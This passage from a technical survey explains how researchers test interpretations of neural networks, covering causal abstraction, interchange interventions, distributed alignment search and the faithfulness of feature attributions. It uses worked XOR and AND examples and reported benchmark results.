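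With Boolean variables, "high expenses" can be a cause, but the explanation doesn't show how far expenses would have to fall to change the prediction. Continuous variables don't give a finite list of cases to check, and researchers would first have to decide which changes to allow and what should count as minimal.

Even when all these choices are settled, one prediction can have many correct explanations. In the tests on random causal models, 68.7% of the completed runs returned more than one minimal cause, and almost 30% returned at least 15. Another 18.3% returned none, because no permitted change moved the output far enough. Limiting the search to causes of at most eight variables would have kept only 59.4% of the causes. In the food-assistance study, every flagged profile had at least 18 causes, and one had 96. Some of these causes included derived variables such as "eligible", which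 a caseworker can't change directly. Strobel and colleagues suggest excluding variables of no practical interest from the candidates, but they don't claim that any of the remaining causes is the best one to give.

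## Mapping a network's internal states to a causal model

Actual causes and minimal sufficient sets describe how a prediction depends on the inputs, so they are the same for two XOR networks that reach the same answers through different hidden nodes. To explain how a network computes its answers, we need a causal model of what happens inside it.

The network's own equations already form such a model, but they don't help people understand the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, therefore ask when a simple algorithm with understandable variables is an accurate summary of the equations, and call this relation *causal abstraction*. Researchers usually test for it in three steps:

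1. Propose a causal model of the task, with named variables between the input and the output.
2. Align each of these variables with part of the network, such as a group of nodes.
3. Make matching changes to the variable and to the aligned part, and check whether the causal model and the network still give the same output.

### Interchange interventions

The standard change in the third step is an *interchange intervention*, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. We run the network on the source and record the activity of the aligned nodes. We then run it on the base, but overwrite those nodes with the recorded activity. We likewise run the causal model on the base, but set the aligned variable to the value it had on the source.

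Suppose the lender's network approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt by more than 30,000, and we think a certain group of nodes represents that difference. The base applicant earns 40,000 and owes 25,000, so the network refuses the loan. The source applicant earns 60,000 and owes 10,000. If the base applicant had the source's difference of 50,000, the causal model would approve the loan. If we are right about the nodes, copying their activity from the source run into the base run should make the network approve it too.

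Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define *interchange intervention accuracy* as the share of interchanges on which the two outputs agree. For a variable $V$ aligned with the nodes $\Pi$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{b,\,s} \big[\, C_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = N_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(s)}(b) \,\big]$$

Here $C$ is the causal model, $N$ is the network, $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source and $n$ is the number of possible inputs. The arrow means "overwritten with", and the bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. An accuracy of 100% over all pairs means the causal model is an abstraction of the network under this alignment. Real networks have too many pairs to check them all, so researchers test a sample.

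### Right answers from a different mechanism

Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which a network computes "$a$ and $b$" correctly but fails this test. It has two hidden nodes and answers "true" if its output is above zero:

$$h_1 = 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad h_2 = 0.05a + 0.5b, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

| Input $(a, b)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(0, 0)** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
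| **(1, 0)** | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| **(0, 1)** | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| **(1, 1)** | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The proposed causal model stores $a$ in one variable and $b$ in another, then checks whether both are true. We align the first variable with $h_1$ and the second with $h_2$. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, we interchange the first variable. Both variables in the causal model are now true, so its answer is "true". In the network, the interchange changes $h_1$ to 0.45 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.5, so the output is −0.05, which means "false".

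Each variable has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 interchanges. The network and the causal model disagree on six of them, so the accuracy is 81.25%. This is not much better than the 75% that a network would score by always answering "false", which is the causal model's answer in 24 of the 32 cases. Of the eight interchanges that should give "true", the network gets only two right. In both, the base and the source are (1, 1), so the interchange changes nothing.

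The rule "IF $a$ = 1 AND $b$ = 1 THEN true, otherwise false" has perfect fidelity here, but the network does not compute it with one node for each condition. Each node also carries a little of the other input, and the network's output would not get above zero without these small contributions.

The failures involve hidden states that none of the four inputs produces, such as 0.45 and 0.5 together. They matter to someone who wants to edit $h_1$ as if it stored $a$, but not to someone who only wants to predict the network's answers. Geiger and colleagues also used interchanges to train networks. In this example, one training step on one failed interchange raised the accuracy to 100% without changing any of the four answers.

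The same test can distinguish mechanisms for XOR. Consider again the small network with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ and $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, and count any output above 0.5 as 1. Two causal models both give the right answer on every input:

| Variable aligned with $h_1$ | Variable aligned with $h_2$ | Answer is 1 if | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **at least one input is high** | both are high | the first holds and the second doesn't | 32 of 32 (100%) |
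| **only $a$ is high** | only $b$ is high | either holds | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |

We can tell the two causal models apart only by testing inside the network. For example, suppose (0, 0) is the base, (1, 1) is the source, and we interchange the first variable. The network's output becomes 2 − 0 = 2, which counts as 1. The first causal model also gives 1, because "at least one is high" now holds and "both are high" doesn't. The second gives 0, because neither of its variables holds. Swapping the nodes matched to its variables doesn't improve the second model's score.

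### Implications between neurons

In *Neuron Dependency Graphs*, Hu and Tian (2022) extracted a causal model from the network instead of proposing one. They treated each neuron as either active or inactive and looked for implications that nearly always held in the training data. In a network that sorted handwritten digits into even and odd, neuron 31 was nearly always active when neuron 28 was, and neuron 26 was nearly always inactive when the network predicted "even". A *neuron dependency graph* has an arrow for each such implication, so it is in effect a set of if-then rules about the network's internal states.

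The implications also held on test data in networks that processed images, text and program code. However, an implication is only an association. Hu and Tian even found implications between neurons in two separately trained networks, which can't affect each other.

Hu and Tian therefore tested the graphs by intervening on the network. To make it predict the digit 2, they first found neurons whose activity was sufficient for that prediction, then activated the neurons that had to be active whenever the first set was. This changed the network's predictions, and they concluded that the graph was a causal abstraction of the network. The method adds a causal test to rule extraction. But making a network predict a chosen class is a less demanding test than checking what happens across many pairs of inputs, since several different interventions might produce the same class.

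### Variables spread over many neurons

So far, each variable has had its own neurons. In practice one neuron often contributes to several concepts, and one concept is often spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network that computes "$a$ and $b$". Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees:

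$$h_1 = 0.94a - 0.34b, \qquad h_2 = 0.34a + 0.94b, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying $h_1$ should give "true". Instead, the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false". But rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that equal $a$ and $b$. If we copy the first of these from the source and then undo the rotation, the output is 0.08 and the answer is "true". The network therefore stores the two inputs separately, each as a combination of both neurons.

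*Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates each variable should have.
2. Start with a random rotation of the layer's activity.
3. Rotate the states for a base and a source, copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the output with the causal model's, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference. Leave the network's weights unchanged.
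5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many pairs of inputs.

Geiger and colleagues applied this to BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", but adding "not" to both reverses the relation. The causal model has one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. They found a rotation of BERT's ninth layer with an interchange accuracy of 100%. The closest alignment with individual neurons reached 51%. These figures come from the pairs used to learn the rotation, so they don't show how well it works on new pairs.

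Even the perfect score was misleading. Geiger and colleagues used a second rotation to split the supposed "implies" variable into one part for each word, with 98% accuracy. The layer apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. Interchanging both words changes the answer in the same way as interchanging the relation, so the original test could not distinguish the two possibilities.

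A different network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. The researchers could not split the first layer's variable for "the left pair matches" in this way, so the network seems to have computed the relation itself in that layer.

### What the MIB benchmark found

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of locating causal variables in small open language models. One task was adding two-digit numbers, with a variable for carrying the one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, only the base requires a carry, so replacing its carry value with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

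The table gives results for the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. The first figure is the interchange accuracy averaged over layers, and the second is the accuracy at the best layer. The variable in the first column is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice science question.

| | Position of the answer | Carrying the one | Language of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distributed alignment search** | 74%, 84% | 54%, 65% | 63%, 70% |
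| **Selected neurons** | 69%, 82% | 47%, 58% | 58%, 64% |
| **Selected autoencoder signals** | 55%, 67% | 38%, 55% | 55%, 57% |
| **The whole layer state** | 47%, 72% | 35%, 45% | 47%, 57% |

Distributed alignment search usually did best. Mueller and colleagues were not surprised, because it was the only method compared that shapes its coordinates to fit the causal model. The autoencoder signals come from *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks like the one Friedman and colleagues used to split up the activity of GPT-2's attention heads. These signals were no better than ordinary neurons here, though researchers had hoped they would correspond to concepts. They have also done poorly when used to steer a model's behaviour in tests.

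No method found convincing evidence of a carry variable. Results on Gemma 2, a smaller model, were no better than chance. These models may not compute a carry at all, or they may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate.

### With a flexible enough map, almost any algorithm fits

A rotation is one kind of *alignment map*, a reversible function that translates a layer's state into new coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, so researchers could use a more complicated map to look for variables that rotations miss. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible function is allowed, practically every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it.

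In the XOR network, the causal model with "only $a$ is high" and "only $b$ is high" agreed with the network on 62.5% of interchanges. The hidden state is $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$ for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer doesn't record which input was high, and no alignment map could raise the agreement to 100%.

We can add a third hidden node that copies $a$ but has no effect on the output. The four inputs then have four different hidden states, so a map can relabel them as "only $a$", "only $b$" and so on. An interchange may produce a combination of labels that belongs to no input. We can choose the map so that it translates every such combination back into a hidden state that gives the answer the causal model predicts. The interchange accuracy then rises to 100%, although the network computes XOR exactly as before.

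The general theorem has five conditions:

- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs must have different states in every layer.
- Every layer must have some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network must have enough nodes, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network must solve the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for real networks. They prove, for example, that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second one if we ignore rounding.

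The theorem only proves that a suitable map exists, so the researchers tried to learn such maps. Their language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The causal model's only variable records the order of the names. Only the two larger language models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, had learned the task. But a flexible map, itself a neural network, reached 100% interchange accuracy even on untrained models with random weights, so the accuracy came from the map and not from any algorithm in the model.

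### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-weight model, a linear map became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, while the flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. This suggests that the linear map was detecting something the model had learned.

But the restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear "onion" pattern. It adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. This gives the assumption some support, but linear searches would tend to miss such variables.

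Linear maps can also fit too well. Geiger and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to random networks that performed at chance on the object-pair task. It failed on small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A large layer provides so many random directions that some happen to work. Sutter and colleagues likewise found linear maps whose interchange accuracy exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

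Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy was low. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. But the new inputs must differ from the old ones in a relevant way, because the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names. The private test set for MIB's version of this task also contains new names.

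Neither reply proves that an alignment is correct. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no agreed way to do this. They had the same problem with *probes*, small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activity, and never settled it.

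### Finding where an interpretation works

Even with a suitable map, an accuracy of 78% is hard to interpret, because the causal model might be slightly wrong everywhere, or right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by linking two inputs if interchanges between them work in both directions, then looking for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They also train a classifier to predict a new input's group. If it succeeds, the groups reflect a real difference between inputs rather than an accident of the sample.

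One test used Gemma 2 and prompts containing ten facts, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and a question about one of them. According to the causal model, the language model works out the position of the relevant fact and then looks up the answer there. Only 24% of the input pairs were linked. In nearly all the inputs that fitted the causal model, the question was about one of the first three facts or the last one. On new inputs selected by this rule, interchange accuracy was 90%. A classifier based on the language model's internal signals selected inputs with an accuracy of 98%.

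High accuracy within a group can be trivial, though. Li and colleagues also studied a rotation meant to isolate a city's language in Llama 3.1. Its overall accuracy was 14.3%, but it reached about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. If both cities in a pair have the same language, interchanging the language should change nothing, so coordinates with no effect on the output would also score well. Li and colleagues concluded that the rotation had not captured language in general.

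The groups can also show how to improve a causal model. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "($p$ and $q$) or $r$" from three comparisons between symbols, and began with a causal model that contained only the final answer. One place in the network matched this answer on about 78% of interchanges. The match held for interchanges within the group of inputs where "$p$ and $q$" was false and within the group where it was true, but not for interchanges between the two groups.

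This makes sense if that place stores only $r$. When "$p$ and $q$" is false, $r$ alone determines the answer. When it is true, the answer is "true" whatever $r$ is. But suppose the source's answer is "true" only because "$p$ and $q$" is true, so its $r$ is false. Copying that $r$ into a base where "$p$ and $q$" is false gives "false", although the causal model predicts "true".

Li and colleagues therefore added a variable for "$p$ and $q$" and repeated the process, which split that variable into $p$ and $q$. The resulting causal model matched the original formula rather than "($p$ or $r$) and ($q$ or $r$)", which gives the same answers by different steps. They built the model without proposing its intermediate variables in advance, but they described the groups using the truth values of $p$, $q$ and $r$, which they already knew to be relevant. They acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined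 task and has mostly been tried on simple causal models.

### Checking the measure of accuracy

Interchange accuracy can be high for a causal model that is wrong. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more than thirty measures can detect such errors. The researchers built ten simulated systems whose correct explanations they knew, including a gas of colliding particles, a population of predators and prey, an early microprocessor and a small transformer built from a known program. They also made incorrect explanations of each system and checked whether the measures detected them.

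Measures that only compared outputs on ordinary inputs were unreliable. In six further experiments, each with a subtle error, interchange accuracy detected only two of the errors. Interchange accuracy checks only the final output, so it can miss a wrong intermediate variable. It also doesn't test the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. For example, an explanation of the XOR network that mentioned only $h_1$ would wrongly imply that $h_2$ doesn't matter.

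Méloux and colleagues' own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, detected all six errors. It sets one or more variables in the causal model to chosen values, makes the matching changes in the system, and averages the difference between the results:

$$\mathrm{CAE} = E\big[\,D\big(C(do(\nu)),\ \tau(M(do(\mu)))\big)\,\big]$$

Here $\nu$ is the intervention on the causal model $C$, $\mu$ is the matching intervention on the system $M$, $\tau$ translates the system's state into the causal model's variables, and $D$ measures the difference. Some of the tests also add noise to the parts that the explanation leaves out, which should have no effect if those parts don't matter. Without these tests, the measure missed two of the six errors.

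About 30 interventions were enough to detect most errors, but rare errors require more. If an explanation is wrong on 1% of inputs, about 300 random tests give a 95% chance of including at least one of those inputs. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of tests needed depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network.

The measure only partly answers Sutter and colleagues' objection. It requires each variable to have a separate part of the system, which rules out the map that mixed all three nodes of the XOR network. But Méloux and colleagues accept that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

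### How certain the accuracy is

Researchers often test a few thousand interchanges and report a single percentage. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds a margin of error. If someone fixes the number of tests in advance, the number needed for a margin of $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$ is at most

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, a margin of five percentage points takes 738 tests and a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

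This formula doesn't apply if researchers keep checking the result and stop when it looks good, because they could stop after a run of lucky tests. Asiaee instead uses *confidence sequences*, whose margins hold at every stage at once, so researchers can stop whenever they like. A version that accounts for how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than a simpler one.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on interchanges that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this but weights the results to compensate. If an interchange is three times as likely to be chosen as it was originally, its result counts one third as much. In experiments on image classifiers and GPT-2 small, the method confirmed some claims of high accuracy but showed that some apparent differences between methods could be due to chance.

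The result depends on which interventions the researchers sample. Interchanging each variable with a probability of 10% is a much milder test than interchanging each with a probability of 50%, and the same causal model can score differently on the two. The margin of error covers only sampling uncertainty, so a contrived alignment map that makes a wrong causal model fit every interchange would score 100% with a very small margin.

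## Testing attributions by changing the input

Interchange interventions test a causal mapping by changing a network's internal state and checking whether the mapping predicts the result. Researchers test attribution scores in a similar way, usually by changing the input. If a network's prediction of "dog" depends more on the dog's head than on the grass, covering the head should change the output more than covering the grass. The tests differ in how they change the input and in what counts as success.

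### Five common tests

*Deletion* replaces features one at a time with a fill-in value, such as black for a pixel, starting with the highest-scoring feature. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly. *Insertion* starts with an input made entirely of fill-in values and restores the features in the same order, so good scores should make the output rise quickly. If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring features out of $d$, the two measures are

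$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x \text{ without } T_k), \qquad \mathrm{Insertion} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x \text{ with only } T_k)$$

The deletion score is the area under the curve of the output against the number of features removed, and the insertion score is the corresponding area as features are restored. A good attribution has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency* test a single set $T$ of selected features, such as the two with the highest scores:

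$$\mathrm{Comp}(T) = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } T), \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(T) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with only } T)$$

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the selected features. Low sufficiency is the good result, despite the name, because it means the selected features alone keep the output close to its original value.

*Infidelity* tests the scores themselves and not just their order. It subtracts a random change $I$ from the input, uses the scores $\phi$ to predict how far the output will fall, and averages the squared error:

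$$\mathrm{Infidelity} = E\Big[\Big(\sum_i \phi_i I_i - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

A related measure removes many random sets of features and correlates each set's total score with the resulting fall in output. Doubling every score leaves this correlation unchanged but usually changes the infidelity.

### How the tests can disagree

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small example in which these tests prefer different explanations. The model has four features, A to D. Each is 1 in the input and becomes 0 when we remove it. The output is 20 with all four features, and 0 with one or none. The other outputs we need are:

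| Features kept | BCD | ACD | ABD | ABC | AB | BC | CD | AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | 8 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The next table compares three explanations. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use each explanation's two highest-scoring features, and infidelity removes one feature at a time.

| Scores of A, B, C, D | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) | Deletion (low) | Insertion (high) |
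|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **12, 3, 2, 1** | 0 | 19 | 14 | 14 | 40 |
| **2, 4, 3, 1** | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 22 | 46 |
| **2, 1, 4, 3** | 28 | 14 | 19 | 19 | 43 |

Deletion and insertion rank the three explanations in opposite orders. With the scores 12, 3, 2 and 1, deletion removes A first and the output drops to 8, then to 6, 0 and 0, for a total of 14. Insertion restores A, B, C and D in turn, and the output is 0, 1, 19 and 20, for a total of 40, the lowest of the three. The scores 2, 4, 3 and 1 do worst on deletion but best on insertion, because B and C together already give 7.

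Both tests are correct. Removing A from the full input lowers the output by 12, more than removing any other feature, but A contributes little unless C or D is also present. Whether A is the most important feature therefore depends on whether we start with all the features or none.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency reflect the earlier distinction between what would have changed a prediction and what was enough for it. For the applicant with both a high income and a guarantor, an explanation that includes only the income has perfect sufficiency, since the income alone is enough for approval. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because the guarantor is enough for approval without the income. For XOR, if we remove a feature by averaging over its values, the expected output is 0.5 both without $x_1$ and with only $x_1$. An explanation that includes only $x_1$ therefore has the best possible comprehensiveness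 and the worst possible sufficiency.

Disagreements like these also occur outside constructed examples. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful.

### When removal creates a strange input

If covering a dog's head with a grey patch lowers the output, the network may have lost information it was using, or it may be reacting unpredictably to an out-of-distribution input, since no training photograph had such a patch. The tests above can't distinguish between these causes.

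A network's output can change greatly even when the input has lost almost no information. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network misclassified about half of the copies of an image after random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 was added to them. With the limit raised to 0.06, the network misclassified 85% of the copies, although they still closely resembled the original.

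The fill-in value can also add information. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave a network images made entirely of fill-in values. For most of the fill-ins they tried, the network confidently predicted some class. A patch that looks empty to a person may therefore act as evidence for a class in the network's prediction.

Picard and colleagues compared attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image network, using 11 ways of filling in removed pixels, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. How the methods ranked on the deletion test depended greatly on the fill-in, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a fill-in that suited it.

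The same problem arises in the linear model $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 5). Replacing $x_1$ with zero lowers the output by 2, and replacing $x_2$ with zero lowers it by 5, so the deletion test favours methods that rank $x_2$ first, such as gradient times input and occlusion. Subtracting random noise with a mean of 0.5 instead lowers the output on average by 1 for $x_1$ and by 0.5 for $x_2$, so the test then favours plain gradients, which rank $x_1$ first.

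Picard and colleagues present both results as general for linear models. They add the noise rather than subtract it, so strictly speaking the reverse order is best. Either way, the best order with noise depends only on the weights, while the best order with zeros also depends on the features' values.

For XOR at (1, 0), removing the first input by setting it to 0 changes the output, but removing the second this way does not. If we set removed inputs to 1 instead, only removing the second changes the output. A deletion test that fills in zeros therefore favours Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0), while one that fills in ones favours a baseline of (1, 1). When a test and a method use the same values for missing features, the test can't check whether those values were a sensible choice.

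Insertion gave much more stable rankings on ResNet50, but for a bad reason: it mainly rewards methods that quickly turn an image unlike the training data into one that resembles it. Insertion starts with an image made only of fill-in values, and Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images that were still far from the training data. Most of the deletion score comes from images closer to the training data, but deletion's rankings depend on the fill-in values. Earlier researchers had proposed subtracting one score from the other, but this did not make the rankings stable either.

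A good fill-in should remove information and still leave a familiar-looking input. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the network's outputs fell, and familiarity by how close the altered image was to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The existing fill-ins that removed more information also produced less familiar images.

Using an image generator to paint over the removed region doesn't solve this. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If we remove the snow, the generator is likely to paint in more snow, because snow fits the rest of the picture. The output then stays high, and the background wrongly appears not to matter.

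Picard and colleagues propose searching for an image that makes every value in the network's second-to-last layer zero, then using its pixels as the fill-in. This gave a better balance than the other fill-ins. But the image differs from network to network, and the search may not find the best one.

Researchers can also end up designing methods to do well on the tests. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, examined versions of Integrated Gradients that use image generators to choose the path and its starting point. One of these, DiffIG, steers its paths with a reward based on the same deletion and insertion measure its developers used to evaluate it. Without the steering, DiffIG still achieved 96% to 99% of its best result. In Kavak and Wachinger's own tests, on three datasets and two types of network, straight paths from random noise did as well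 as or better than generated paths on deletion and insertion.

### Removing features and retraining

Another approach is to let a network get used to the holes. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their test is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Score every feature of every training and test input with the attribution method.
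2. In each input, replace the highest-scoring features, such as the top 30% of pixels, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training inputs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test inputs, and repeat with other percentages.

The new network was trained on many inputs with holes, so a fall in accuracy is better evidence that the removed features carried useful information. In this test, removing the pixels that several popular attribution methods scored highest lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random.

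*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later ran ROAR on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. Networks retrained without the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked as most important kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a backward pass, did no better. Removing the pixels ranked highest by four other methods reduced accuracy.

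Smoothing the maps from one of those four methods made its results as good as the best. Smoothing gives neighbouring pixels similar scores, so ROAR removes whole patches instead of scattered dots. A new network can often infer a missing dot from the pixels around it, but not a missing patch. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ROAR results partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the network or the attribution method. It recommends reporting ROAR results together with a measure of how much neighbouring scores vary.

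The main objection to ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is not the one we wanted to explain. In the earlier example, the model copies $x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. An explanation that gives all the credit to $x_1$ is right about this model. But if we remove $x_1$ and retrain, the new model copies $x_2$ and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation appears to fail. ROAR tests whether the removed features contained information that the remaining ones lack, which depends on the data as much as on the model.

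Retraining can also let the network learn from which inputs were replaced. Suppose we use Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) to explain XOR of two inputs, each 0 or 1. We then replace the higher-scoring input with 0.5. If the scores are tied, we replace the first input.

| Original input | Scores | After removal | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 0)** | 1, 0 | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| **(0, 1)** | 0, 1 | (0, 0.5) | 1 |
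| **(0, 0)** | 0, 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| **(1, 1)** | 0, 0 | (0.5, 1) | 0 |

A new network can learn that (0, 0.5) always has the label 1 and (0.5, 1) always has the label 0. It can then be right on three of the four inputs, even though one coordinate alone gives no information about the XOR label. If we had removed the first coordinate every time, the network could have been right only half the time. ROAR would therefore underestimate how much information the attribution method had removed.

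ROAR is expensive too, because every attribution method needs a newly trained network for each percentage of features removed.

### Training the model on missing inputs

A developer can avoid the mismatch between the tested network and the deployed one by including inputs with missing features in the original training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does this with Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. The developers replaced a random share of the words in each training text with a placeholder, from almost none to almost all. Test inputs with one word or most words replaced therefore resemble the inputs the model was trained on.

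The paper sets two conditions for faithful scores. *Validity* requires the changes used to define or test the scores to be of a kind that the model met in training. *Agreement* requires the scores to predict the effect of each change to within a chosen tolerance $\xi$:

$$\big|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}\big| \leq \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell$ is the actual change in the model's output, and $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$ is the change the scores predict. Infidelity also measures the error in this kind of prediction, but it averages the errors, so it can be low even when the error on a rare change is large.

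For XOR, a network trained with inputs hidden at random should learn to output 0.5 whenever $x_1$ or $x_2$ is missing. This is the correct output given the remaining inputs, and it no longer depends on whether someone fills in zeros or ones.

However, such a network learns to infer missing features from the remaining ones. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, hiding $x_1$ has no effect as long as $x_2$ is visible. Removing a feature is then more like conditioning than intervening, so it is better suited to studying what information a feature carries than which input the model uses.

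Hiding words in a way the model saw in training also doesn't guarantee accurate scores. Steerling-8B's input scores come from Integrated Gradients, which follows a path from a baseline, here the placeholder, to each word. In training, the model sees either the placeholder or a word, never a mixture of 40% of one and 60% of the other. The middle of the path may therefore be unfamiliar to the model, although the paper describes the path as consisting of states the model was trained on. Comparing the scores with the measured effect of hiding words would show how much this matters. The paper tracks four interpretability measures as the model grows, but they all concern its internal concepts rather than these input scores.

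The approach has limited use for existing models. The paper credits Madsen and colleagues with a 2024 version that adds the masking during fine-tuning, a shorter period of extra training. This takes much less computation than training from scratch, but it still changes the model, as ROAR does. Unlike with ROAR, a developer can then deploy the fine-tuned model, so the explanations describe the model people use.

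### Testing scores for internal signals

Researchers also apply attribution methods to signals inside a language model, where they can test a score by changing the signal directly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 small, using a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of a middle layer into 32,768 signals.

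They trained a linear classifier to tell from these signals whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and it was right 76% of the time. They then used SHAP to score how much each signal contributed to the classifier's output. They repeated this with a small neural network as the classifier.

To test the scores, they *steered* the language model by increasing the activity of one signal at the last word of a sentence. They measured how far this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The main test covered 116 signals that were active in at least 5% of the sentences and had a non-zero weight in the linear classifier. The table shows how strongly the scores' ranking of the signals correlated with the measured effects.

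| Scores | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| **SHAP, linear classifier** | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| **SHAP, small neural network** | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| **Weights of the linear classifier** | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Signals with larger SHAP scores tended to have larger effects, but the relationship was weak. The scores did not reliably predict whether a signal would push the model towards "wonderful" or "awful", and the classifier's plain weights predicted this much better. The weak relationship with effect size is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the test on ten random samples of 20 signals, none of the individual results remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

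These results are weaker evidence about SHAP than they seem, because the scores explain the classifiers while the test measures what GPT-2 does. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to find out whether the scores identify signals that matter to the language model. SHAP's scores are exact for the linear classifier, so low correlations can arise because the classifier relies on signals that GPT-2 hardly uses when choosing between the two words.

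The way they averaged the scores also made direction hard to predict. For a linear classifier, a signal's score on one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activity there and its average activity in a comparison sample. Over many sentences, the positive and negative differences mostly cancel. The remainder depends largely on chance differences between the 2,000 sentences they scored and the 100 in the comparison sample, so the sign of the average score reveals little about the signal.

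Scores for individual sentences avoid this cancellation, and they did somewhat better. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off active signals in 100 sentences and compared the effects with each sentence's own scores. The average correlation with direction was still weak, at 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores.

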